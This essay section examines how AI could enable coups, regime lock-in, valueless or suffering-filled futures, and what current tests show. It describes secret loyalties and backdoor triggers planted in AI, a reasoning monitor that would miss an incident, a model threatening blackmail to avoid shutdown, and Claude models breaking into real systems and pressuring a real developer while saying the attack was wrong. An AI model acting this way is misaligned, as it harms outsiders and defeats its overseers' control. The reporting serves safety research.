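Christiano and Shulman answered several of Critch's stories by saying that loyal AI would warn its owners and work for them. But AI that served its owners perfectly could still cause a catastrophe if the owners were few and wanted to rule. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does learn to make its AI loyal, and a small committee then controls the world's most powerful system. A group like that could govern without the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers.

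A small group's rule might also never end. Lock-in means that a set of rulers, institutions or values becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it. The world dictatorship in Greaves's example, which has a 1% chance of ever falling, comes close to lock-in.

### People who could refuse

No one can overthrow a government alone. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of the special unit that was supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Plotters also need to convince officers who don't support them that the coup will succeed, which is why they usually try to seize the television station early.

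Refusing an order does not always stop it from being carried out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other units carried out the order. Still, the leadership had to find commanders who would obey. In a plot to seize power, any commander the plotters approach may report them.

AI could remove a coup plotter's uncertainty about whether commanders will obey. Suppose that a coup fails if any one of 20 commanders refuses, and that each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 obey only about 12% of the time. If 20 copies of one AI system hold those posts, each with the same 90% chance of obeying, they will probably all decide the same way, so the chance that all obey is close to 90%. The plotters could learn beforehand whether the system would obey by running it through a simulated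 coup. They could not test a general this way without revealing their plan.

### How a few people could stage a coup with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Unlike gradual disempowerment, these scenarios involve people who set out to take power. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson begins by describing how people stage coups without AI.

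One way a head of state or military commander could gain permanent rule is by replacing human staff with AI systems that follow only the leader's orders. Each replacement would have an ordinary justification, such as sparing soldiers' lives or spending less on clerks. But American military officers swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president, and the robots that replaced them would be bound by no such oath. If the robots' instructions ranked the president's orders above the law, a court that ruled against the president would have nobody to enforce the ruling.

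A second route is to build hidden loyalties into AI systems. The head of an AI company, or an employee with the right access, could train a system to serve them while it appeared to serve its customers. Armies might buy robots that passed every security test and later took part in a coup. A system could pass its hidden loyalty on to later systems it helped design, so the plotter might need access only once. Agent-4 deceives its developers in a similar way, but in this case one of the developers intends the deception.

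*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest to build. Crude sabotage, such as making a system less reliable, is much easier. Its example is an autonomous drone that works normally in testing but fails to attack targets that carry the enemy's markers. The paper adds that insiders already know where a company's monitoring is weak, and that executives may face great temptation when their systems suddenly become much more capable.

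Ordinary testing would probably miss a well-made trigger. A trigger made of eight random words from a list of 2,000 would have about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> possibilities. Testers trying a billion a second would need around eight billion years to try them all. Inspectors would instead have to examine how the company trained the system, or study its internal workings. A loyalty without a fixed trigger would be easier to catch, because the system would have to decide for itself when to act and might judge wrongly during a test.

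The remaining route is exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or breaking into computers. A lead matters more when progress is faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At a century per decade, a group one year ahead of its rivals would be ten ordinary years ahead. The institutions that might stop the group would not speed up as much. If events had moved ten times as fast in 1962, leaders would have had about 31 hours to resolve the Cuban missile crisis instead of 13 days.

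Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards for governments and AI companies. The table matches these safeguards to the routes and lists the most likely weakness of each.

| Route | Who could use it most easily | Main safeguard | How the safeguard could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforces loyal to one leader | Heads of state and military commanders | Rules that make official AI systems refuse illegal orders | The leader appoints the people who write the rules |
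| Hidden loyalties | AI company leaders, insiders and foreign spies | Independent audits, and several suppliers for critical systems | The suppliers may all build on the same compromised model |
| Exclusive access to superior AI | AI companies and the officials who oversee them | Access for several parties to the strongest systems | More people can misuse those systems |

AI that refuses illegal orders would act as the Soviet officers did in 1991, but someone has to decide which orders it may refuse. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over safety limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. A government has legitimate reasons not to let a supplier veto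 its military operations, and nothing in this dispute suggests a plot. But the episode shows that one company's refusal achieves little if a competitor takes over the work, much as other units replaced Xu's.

### The gap between internal and public models

AI companies already have a mild form of exclusive access, because they use stronger models than they sell. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model until it had safeguards against the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) also reports that OpenAI planned to give a similar model to only a few companies.

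By August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased system called Model 2 for coding and other work. The company said it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released, scored 50.3%, and the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%.

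The gap seems to have grown since. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some see a solution in selling products built on the models but not the models themselves.

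These reports are evidence that a few organizations could have abilities that legislators, courts and most armies lack. They are much weaker evidence that anyone would use those abilities to seize power, since the companies have ordinary reasons to hold models back. Anthropic described Model 2 as part of its standard research process. One reaction to Mythos Preview in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* was that Anthropic keeps every frontier model internal at first, and that this one was also very expensive to run. Rival companies have strong internal models too, so no single company has exclusive access.

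Mills's sources also cast doubt on whether AI would be obedient enough for a coup. They said the new models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. A plotter could not safely rely on a system like that, so for now the reports give more reason to fear a takeover by AI than a takeover by people using it. That could change quickly if researchers learned to control the models before companies and governments settled who may give them orders.

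Governments also decide who gets access to the best AI. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Officials who can choose which companies get access can reward their friends, but they can also keep a dangerous model away from criminals.

### Why such a regime might not fall

Dictatorships usually end when the ruler dies, the elite splits, the people revolt or a foreign army invades. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI able to do everything humans can would make it technically possible to remove nearly all of these causes. In their view, an institution built on such systems could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years. They don't predict that anyone will build one. They assume the institution would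 start with overwhelming economic and military power, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up.

Human institutions lose sight of their founders' goals partly because the founders write those goals down in a few pages. Judges then argue for centuries about what the words mean, when the founders are no longer there to ask. A digital institution could store a complete AI system that had learned the founders' goals in detail, and consult it about new cases. It could also protect the stored data from decay by comparing several copies every year and restoring whatever the majority contains. If each copy independently has a 1% chance per year of damage at any given point in the file, the majority of three copies is wrong at that point about 0.03% of the time. With 15 copies, it is wrong less than once in a trillion years.

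The same systems could enforce the goals. Copies of one AI could run the police, the army and the factories, and inspectors could regularly compare each copy with the stored original and replace any that had changed. The copies would not grow old or retire, and no new generation with different opinions would take over from them. They could be spread across the planet and beyond it, so a local disaster would not destroy them all.

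### The arithmetic of stability

A regime's half-life is the time by which it has a 50% chance of having fallen. If it has the same chance *p* of falling each year, its half-life is ln 2 / −ln(1 − *p*) years, or about 0.69/*p* when *p* is small.

| Yearly chance of falling | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% |
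| 0.001% | 69,000 years | 99% |

Saying a regime could be permanent is a much stronger claim than saying it could last a long time. Even a regime with a 0.001% yearly risk of collapse has only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years. Its yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million for it to have an even chance of lasting that long. A regime could therefore outlive every human institution and still be far less durable than the one Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

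Nobody knows a regime's yearly risk of falling in advance, and this uncertainty makes very long rule more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose a new regime has a 90% chance of being the kind with a 1% yearly risk, and a 10% chance of being the kind with a 0.001% risk. Its average risk in the first year is about 0.9%, and a regime that kept that risk would have about one chance in 8,500 of lasting 1,000 years. The actual chance is about 10%, because almost every regime of the stable kind would last that long.

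### Would rivals or time bring it down?

These figures leave out rival powers, which have ended many regimes that no internal revolt could have removed. Countries with comparable AI could prevent any one group from ruling the world, but that would not necessarily free the people under each government. Rivals with strong defenses may leave one another alone, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 next to a far richer and freer neighbor. The world might then have several permanent regimes instead of one. Rivals also restrain one another only while they stay close in strength, and a one-year lead during very fast progress might be enough to end that balance.

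Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes, 2021), he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later wrote one. The economist Robin Hanson had also criticized Karnofsky on this point on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

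One reason for doubt is that perfect copying preserves a goal only as its founders stored it. To survive, a regime has to learn about new technologies and threats, and learning can change a system's aims. The regime could keep a frozen original as a judge and let only other systems learn. But an AI frozen in 2040 would have to judge the science of 3040 using explanations from the systems it supervised, which is the same problem human overseers have with AI today. The regime might avoid this by banning research, but it would then be less prepared for surprises.

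The rulers could also turn on one another. Ten people who share control of an AI still need one another's consent, and each has reason to fear that the others will shut them out. The struggle might leave one person in charge or let outsiders regain some power. How good a locked-in future would be depends on which values survive the struggle.

### Concentrated control as a safeguard and a danger

People who want to use AI to seize power have to trust it, so a human coup could lead to an AI takeover. One reader of the online post about *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotter could not easily use other people to keep the AI under control. The same reader joked that if the AI took over a country and then handed it to the plotter, alignment would seem to be working. Lasting rule by a few people is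 therefore most likely where developers have solved alignment.

Reducing the risk of losing control of AI can increase the risk that a few people use it to seize power, and vice versa. A single, closely guarded project is easier to slow down and inspect, but its leaders have fewer rivals to stop them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each developer has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI. A lone developer also has a 20% chance of using its AI to seize power, but with five developers watching one another, the chance that any of them does so is 2%. The chance of at least one disaster is about 24% in both cases. Nobody knows the real figures, and small changes to the invented ones could make either arrangement safer.

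MacAskill and Moorhouse lean toward spreading power. They want democratic countries to divide data centers and the chip supply chain among themselves, and they want many parties to keep access to frontier AI. Keeping the strongest models inside a few companies would concentrate power, though it would also keep the models away from people planning cyberattacks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

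The choice is less stark if governments decide separately how many projects to allow and how many people control them. They could allow one guarded project but require several countries, companies and courts to approve any change in whom its AI obeys. *AI 2040* goes partway toward this by opening data centers to inspectors from both the United States and China. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes explosive. After that, a group that had pulled far ahead would have little reason to sign one.

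## Futures that survive but lose what matters

An agreement to share power determines who controls the future, but not what they do with it. People could avoid extinction and tyranny and still end up in a future that has little value. It might be a rich civilization in which nobody is conscious, one in which vast numbers of beings suffer, or a pleasant world that falls far short of what was possible. Fixing one of these problems can cause another. For example, adding conscious minds to the first civilization also creates beings that can suffer.

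### A civilization with nobody in it

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition could remove consciousness from the world while technology kept improving. In its scenario, researchers gradually learn to split uploads, which are computer copies of human minds, into modules for tasks such as arithmetic, language and planning. An upload then has little reason to do its own arithmetic when it can rent a better module. Next it rents a module for language, and finally one that makes decisions about its personal life. Uploads that keep most of their abilities are less efficient, and rivals that rent modules displace them.

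The result could be an economy far more advanced than ours that contains no conscious being. Most people assume that corporations have no feelings and value them only for what they do for people. Bostrom calls a world that contains only entities like these "an uninhabited society". He returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence*, and Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014) quotes the phrase that made it famous, "A Disneyland with no children." The loss is the absence of experience, not the replacement of people by machines. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, as long as it has experiences.

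Even if the workers stayed conscious, they might do nothing except "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". Humor, dancing and friendship helped our ancestors survive, but nothing guarantees that they will help future minds. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, and uploads could reverse this by copying themselves. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every week, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 weeks. Income per mind would fall toward the cost of computing, as the wages of copied AI workers would. Minds that spent nothing on music would then outcompete minds that spent anything on it.

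The peacock's tail survives as a way of showing off, but Bostrom doubts that play would. Uploads do not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly, much as a lender checks a borrower's bank statements and ignores their expensive watch. Some extravagant displays also have little value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their own wealth.

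Bostrom concludes that if competition pushes in this direction, the only remedy would be a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which could control which minds multiply. Such an order would be uncomfortably close to the permanent rule by a few that others fear.

Bostrom does not predict a civilization without conscious beings, and the argument for one has two gaps. Minds that combine many abilities, as human minds do, may turn out to be the most efficient, and nobody knows whether a mind can do everything a conscious one does without being conscious. Bostrom adds that conscious beings might keep what they own while their share of the economy shrinks. Christiano's argument against Critch implies that this need not harm them.

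Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, is more pessimistic. He thinks fierce competition among minds that can edit themselves must strip away love, art and hobbies. Robin Hanson, who has written about a similar future, thinks it would not necessarily be so bad. Alexander's one hope, in a part of his essay he labeled "total crackpottery", is that patterns in these agents' activity might evolve into living things.

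### Suffering on an enormous scale

A suffering catastrophe is a future with suffering on a far larger scale than any so far, and researchers call the risk of one an s-risk. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts" and sorts them by origin. Incidental suffering is a by-product of some large project, agential suffering is inflicted on purpose, and natural suffering comes from processes that nobody directs.

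Digital minds could suffer as a side effect of economic or scientific work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes scenarios in which trillions of artificial minds do computing work in terrible conditions, or scientists simulating biological evolution accidentally create millions of suffering beings. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) adds that developers might train systems to hide what they want. A system rewarded for cheerful answers would give them whether or not it was in pain, so its owners might never find out.

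Even if people learned that digital workers were suffering, they might not stop it. Most people who eat meat do not doubt that animals feel pain, yet *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) points out that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year. It suggests that this may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. There is more hope for digital workers, because engineers might be able to remove their suffering without making them less useful. The worst cases would then be those in which suffering improved performance or nobody looked for it.

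Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that these risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that superintelligence could help prevent them as well as cause them. The severity claim depends on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the best future is worth 1, extinction 0, and the worst future either −1 or −10,000, depending on the moral view. Someone who accepts −10,000 should prefer extinction to a gamble with a 1 in 5,000 chance of the worst future and the best one otherwise. The probability claim is harder to support because it depends on whether digital minds can suffer.

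*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, found signs that digital minds could face a catastrophe in the near term. The survey's report notes that this could happen even if the overall outcome were good, since most digital minds could flourish while many others suffered. The experts disagreed about whether AI safety would conflict with treating digital minds well. There is some tension, because developers who want to keep control of an AI read its memory and alter its goals, and *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* counts doing this without consent as a violation of autonomy if the system is sentient.

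### Pleasant, and far below what was possible

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that how the future goes depends on more than alignment. They reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that people will lose power permanently if alignment fails and AI will solve the remaining problems if it succeeds. In *No Easy Eutopia*, they ask whether even a happy future would be close to the best one.

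Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people at any time, living on Earth or beyond it. People are free and at peace, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Most readers would gladly accept this future. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that its inhabitants could still make decisions that lose most of what was achievable, and never regret them. The table lists four such decisions and two opposite ways each could go wrong.

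| Decision | One possible mistake | The opposite mistake |
|---|---|---|
| How many beings should exist? | Leaving nearly all galaxies empty | Creating vast numbers of brief or barely happy lives |
| What rights should digital beings have? | Treating them as property | Giving them votes until they outnumber and outvote humans |
| What makes a life go well? | Filling the world with blissful minds that achieve nothing and have no friends | Spending resources on achievement when only experience matters |
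| Who gets the resources of space? | Letting whoever arrives first keep them | Sharing them equally with people who waste them |

Which choice is a mistake depends on which moral view is correct, so there may be no safe middle course. Some historical evidence suggests that serious moral errors can go unnoticed. Most people since agriculture began have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or rigid castes, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Future people could also engineer their own desires until they were content with very little.

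*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a related loss called ikigai risk, after a Japanese word for a reason to live. People would be safe and comfortable but lack purpose because machines did everything better. They would feel this loss, unlike the unnoticed ones in the table, and could look for new purposes.

### Why one missing ingredient might cost nearly everything

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but does not dislike repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the right feelings but does not care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody enjoys them, although Yudkowsky was not sure that such a mind is possible. "A single blow and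 all value shatters," he wrote, adding that only some blows would do this.

How much value a future loses through small shortfalls depends on how the things that matter combine. Suppose a future's value depends on ten factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, and each reaches 80% of its best level. If the factors multiply, the future keeps 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, of the best possible value. If they add, with each contributing a tenth of the total, it keeps 80%.

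| Levels of the ten factors | Value if they multiply | Value if they add |
|---|---|---|
| All at 95% | 60% | 95% |
| All at 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 10% | 91% |
| Nine at 100%, one at zero | 0% | 90% |

If a future's value is the product of ten factors, and each is at 80% of its best level, the future has only about 11% of its possible value. An equally weighted average of the same factors would give 80%. The 11% figure depends on small shortfalls compounding. One missing ingredient can ruin a future without that assumption, as long as nothing else can make up for it. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, multiplies a country's scores for health, education and income and then takes the cube root. A zero on any of them would bring the index to zero, but a country with 80% on all three has an index of 80%.

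Moorhouse and MacAskill model a future's value using five factors, each equally likely to land anywhere between zero and its best level. If the factors multiply, the average future is worth about 3% of the best possible one, while the best one in a thousand is worth about 48%, roughly fifteen times as much. If the factors add, the average future is worth about 50% and the best one in a thousand about 87%, less than twice as much.

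One argument for multiplying the things that make a future valuable, instead of adding them, compares a civilization to a life. Someone with good friends, work and money who also has severe depression may be little better off than the average person, because the depression spoils everything else. This is persuasive within one life, but losses across separate communities add. If one community in ten forgot how to make friends, the other nine would still have friends, and the civilization would lose about a tenth of its value. The argument that a single flaw could ruin the future is therefore strongest when everyone makes the same mistake, for instance because one system runs the world or one set of values has become permanent.

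If value keeps growing with scale, even a civilization of many communities could achieve far less value than was possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on that view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than ordinary ones.

They find that putting a ceiling on value mostly replaces this problem with another, because a small amount of misery can then cancel much of a future's value. Suppose that one solar system of good lives already gets halfway to the ceiling, and that one solar system of miserable lives is equally bad. A civilization across all reachable galaxies would come very close to the ceiling, but a single miserable solar system, about one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources, would take away half of the total.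 Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling is more forgiving, but it has a strange result. A future with a million galaxies of misery, a million of happiness and one extra happy solar system would count as mostly great.

Another objection, from *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, is that the factors being multiplied run from zero to one, so no future in the model can be worse than extinction. Simply allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two of them would multiply to a positive number. The model is useful for comparing good futures, but it does not cover suffering catastrophes.

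### Is a lesser future a catastrophe?

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A pleasant future is worth 11% of the best one if it is exactly as good as an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction. Anyone who accepts that figure should give up a guaranteed pleasant future for a 12% chance of the best one and an 88% chance of extinction. Most people would refuse to stake everyone's life on those odds. Refusing is consistent, but it implies that they value the pleasant future at more than 12% of the best one, so the multiplication does not describe what they care about.

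The two philosophers accept that their conclusion sounds bizarre, but they argue that people are poor judges of how good things could get, since expectations rise with circumstances. A person who gets the one thing they thought they needed soon finds something else missing. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that a common-sense utopia is almost perfect, but it doesn't support the claim that such a utopia is worth only a few percent.

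In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned that describing a future as worth a tiny fraction of the best one creates a false impression. Our own world without its harm and pain might be worth no more than a hundred-thousandth of the best future, though a future described that way may sound barren.

Whether a lesser future is an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity could have expected beforehand. Greaves measures the loss as the fall in the average value of the possible futures. In the five-factor model that average is only about 3%, so a civilization that settled permanently for 5% would have lost nothing by this measure, even though it achieved only about a tenth of what a very lucky one would. When value is easily lost, the average is low to begin with, so an ordinary outcome is a smaller loss. A pleasant world that can still improve is in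 a better position than one that has settled permanently, because its people may yet discover their mistakes.

### Could AI systems be worthy heirs?

Some people would accept AI systems replacing humanity if those successors lived well. Bostrom is indifferent to whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, which leaves room for this view. So does Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of extinction, which applies only if humanity leaves no morally valuable successor. Yudkowsky also accepts a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could never understand, and writes that this is how the future looks "if things go right". He disagrees with the optimists about whether such beings would appear without anyone aiming for them.

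In the LessWrong discussion of *What is human morals and metamorals?*, Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Hanson's point was that if undirected evolution produced something good once, it might do so again. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks fortunate only because we judge it by the values it gave us. This answers Hanson's question about luck, but it also means that successors would be just as satisfied with their own origins. Yudkowsky holds that people must still judge by their own values, because the wish to welcome alien minds is itself a human one.

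Another participant compared human values to the 8,000-part formula that the chess computer Deep Blue used to judge positions. Anyone who lost the formula could build a new one from the goal of winning at chess, so perhaps human values are also replaceable details. A critic answered that the formula was a means to winning, whereas people love their friends for their own sake, so replacement values that dropped friendship would lose part of the goal.

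One estimate in the same discussion was that an evolved alien species would be highly likely to feel something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to want novelty, and unlikely to have a sense of humor. The first two were considered less likely for a paperclip maximizer. Today's language models fit neither description because, as Heylighen stresses, they learn from human writing. That makes worthy heirs more plausible than they seemed in 2009, though a system can write well about friendship without having any. Even if the heirs were worthy, that would not excuse killing the people they replaced.

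### Not knowing who is conscious

Both the empty civilization and the suffering catastrophe depend on whether AI is conscious, which nobody can yet establish. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) separates that question from whether people believe AI is conscious. The table shows the main danger in each case.

| | People believe it is conscious | People believe it is not |
|---|---|---|
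| It is conscious | People may still exploit it | Vast suffering that nobody recognizes |
| It is not conscious | People give resources and power to systems that cannot benefit | Little danger of this kind |

The paper ranks AI suffering as the gravest of the risks it considers. It considers suffering unlikely but still possible if AI is not conscious, because suffering may not require consciousness.

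Running many copies of an AI system does not average out the uncertainty about whether it is conscious. In a made-up example, if a company runs a trillion copies of a system that has a 1% chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious copies is ten billion, more than the human population. But because the copies are alike, either all of them are conscious or none are, so protections for them would be either urgently needed or unnecessary.

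Keeping a large human population guards against a civilization with no conscious beings, because almost nobody doubts that humans are conscious. It does not help digital minds that suffer. Creating fewer digital minds until researchers understand consciousness better would reduce that danger, but companies would give up profits from systems that may feel nothing.

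## What present AI systems show

Researchers can test whether an AI system deceives people, resists shutdown or ignores the limits of its task, though nobody can yet test whether it is conscious. These tests are mostly relevant to active loss of control. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser.

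Abilities have grown quickly since then. By August, Claude models were doing most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Inc. Russia reported these figures from a November letter to the British prime minister by the leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The leaders wrote that they had no reliable evidence that present safeguards would control more powerful systems. It is harder to find out whether systems tend to use their abilities against people.

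### Experiments up to mid-2025

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that theorists associate with loss of control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Their term "weakly plausible" means that the evidence points toward a property but has significant weaknesses. It does not describe how probable the property is.

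| Property | Rating | Evidence and its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Several studies found it, but most had instructed or strongly nudged the models |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) | Weakly plausible | Models trained on small cheats sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward, in under 1% of cases and after artificial training |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Models resisted shutdown in staged crises that left them few other choices |
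| Agency | Weakly plausible | Models finished coding and other technical tasks alone, but no study tried dangerous ones |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Models did better than the comparison groups, but only under controlled conditions |
| Learning the wrong goal | Weakly plausible | One study, which may show inconsistent behavior instead |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | One study for and one against |
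| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The strongest study found against it, and the positive ones could not rule out memorized answers |

No study received a good rating for whether its findings hold outside the laboratory. This is partly unavoidable, because no responsible researcher would release a system onto the internet to see whether it could survive there. The ratings also depend on how strict the judges are. Stricter judges would find only deception plausible, and only weakly, while more generous judges would find both deception and agency highly plausible.

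The best-known study of self-preservation shows why the ratings are low. Researchers at Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers removed the harmless options one at a time until few were left. In July 2025 AISI criticized such work for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, and compared it with the 1970s studies that credited apes with sign language. The researchers replied that they wanted to find out what a model can do under pressure. That is a fair defense, but such a test gives little evidence of how often models would behave this way.

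Uuk and colleagues leave out passive loss of control and cover models released up to mid-2025. Their doubts about situational awareness are now outdated, at least on recognizing tests, because the models of 2026 often notice that they may be in one. Some of the newest evidence about these models' tendencies comes from unplanned events.

### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts described a fictional target and told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Testers had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

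In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents, which it had found among 141,006 test runs. It attributed them mainly to the faulty setup, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation after studying the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information the original had received, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, a conclusion the original had clearly drawn about 1% of the time during the incident.

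The investigators then replayed parts of the incident with changes. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% at one point in the run. It went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When they told it outright that the system was live on the public internet, it never used its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

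The model stopped in 90% of replays when it had just been reminded which systems belonged to the exercise, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent activity outweighs its instructions. The model was probably not determined to attack outsiders, since a reminder often stopped it, but it did not reliably respect them either, since it needed reminding.

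The other two models Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realized its surroundings were real, although it carried on in most replays.

In all four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide. The company drew these conclusions about its own products, and it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate them. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

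The three incidents disclosed in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. That does not show that the tendency is rare, because few runs may have offered the opportunity. In a simulated exercise Anthropic built that could be solved only by going outside its limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

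Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the problem. One type of AI monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was at risk.

### Saying one thing and doing another

In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project run by someone unconnected with the test, and used fake identities to pressure that person. The attempt failed.

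*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared what the model did with what it said when asked. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence to this summary that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the attack.

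After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section forbidding the attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked when they said that doing so would cause harm. For some of them, this mismatch between words and actions was smaller when the researchers asked only whether the person was real. Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than any other model for believing that its target was simulated. For example, it treated signs that the person used AI coding assistants as proof that the person was made up, though many real programmers use them. The researchers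 found no clearly bad arguments that the target was real.

This complicates Heylighen's argument that language models absorb human values from human writing. Mythos 5 could say what was wrong with the attack, but it did not reliably act on that knowledge. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behavior may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not check this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

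Some features of the test made bad behavior more likely. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had accidentally set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more extreme options, and had not thought it necessary to forbid them from deceiving people. The behavior also varied between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic separately replayed the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

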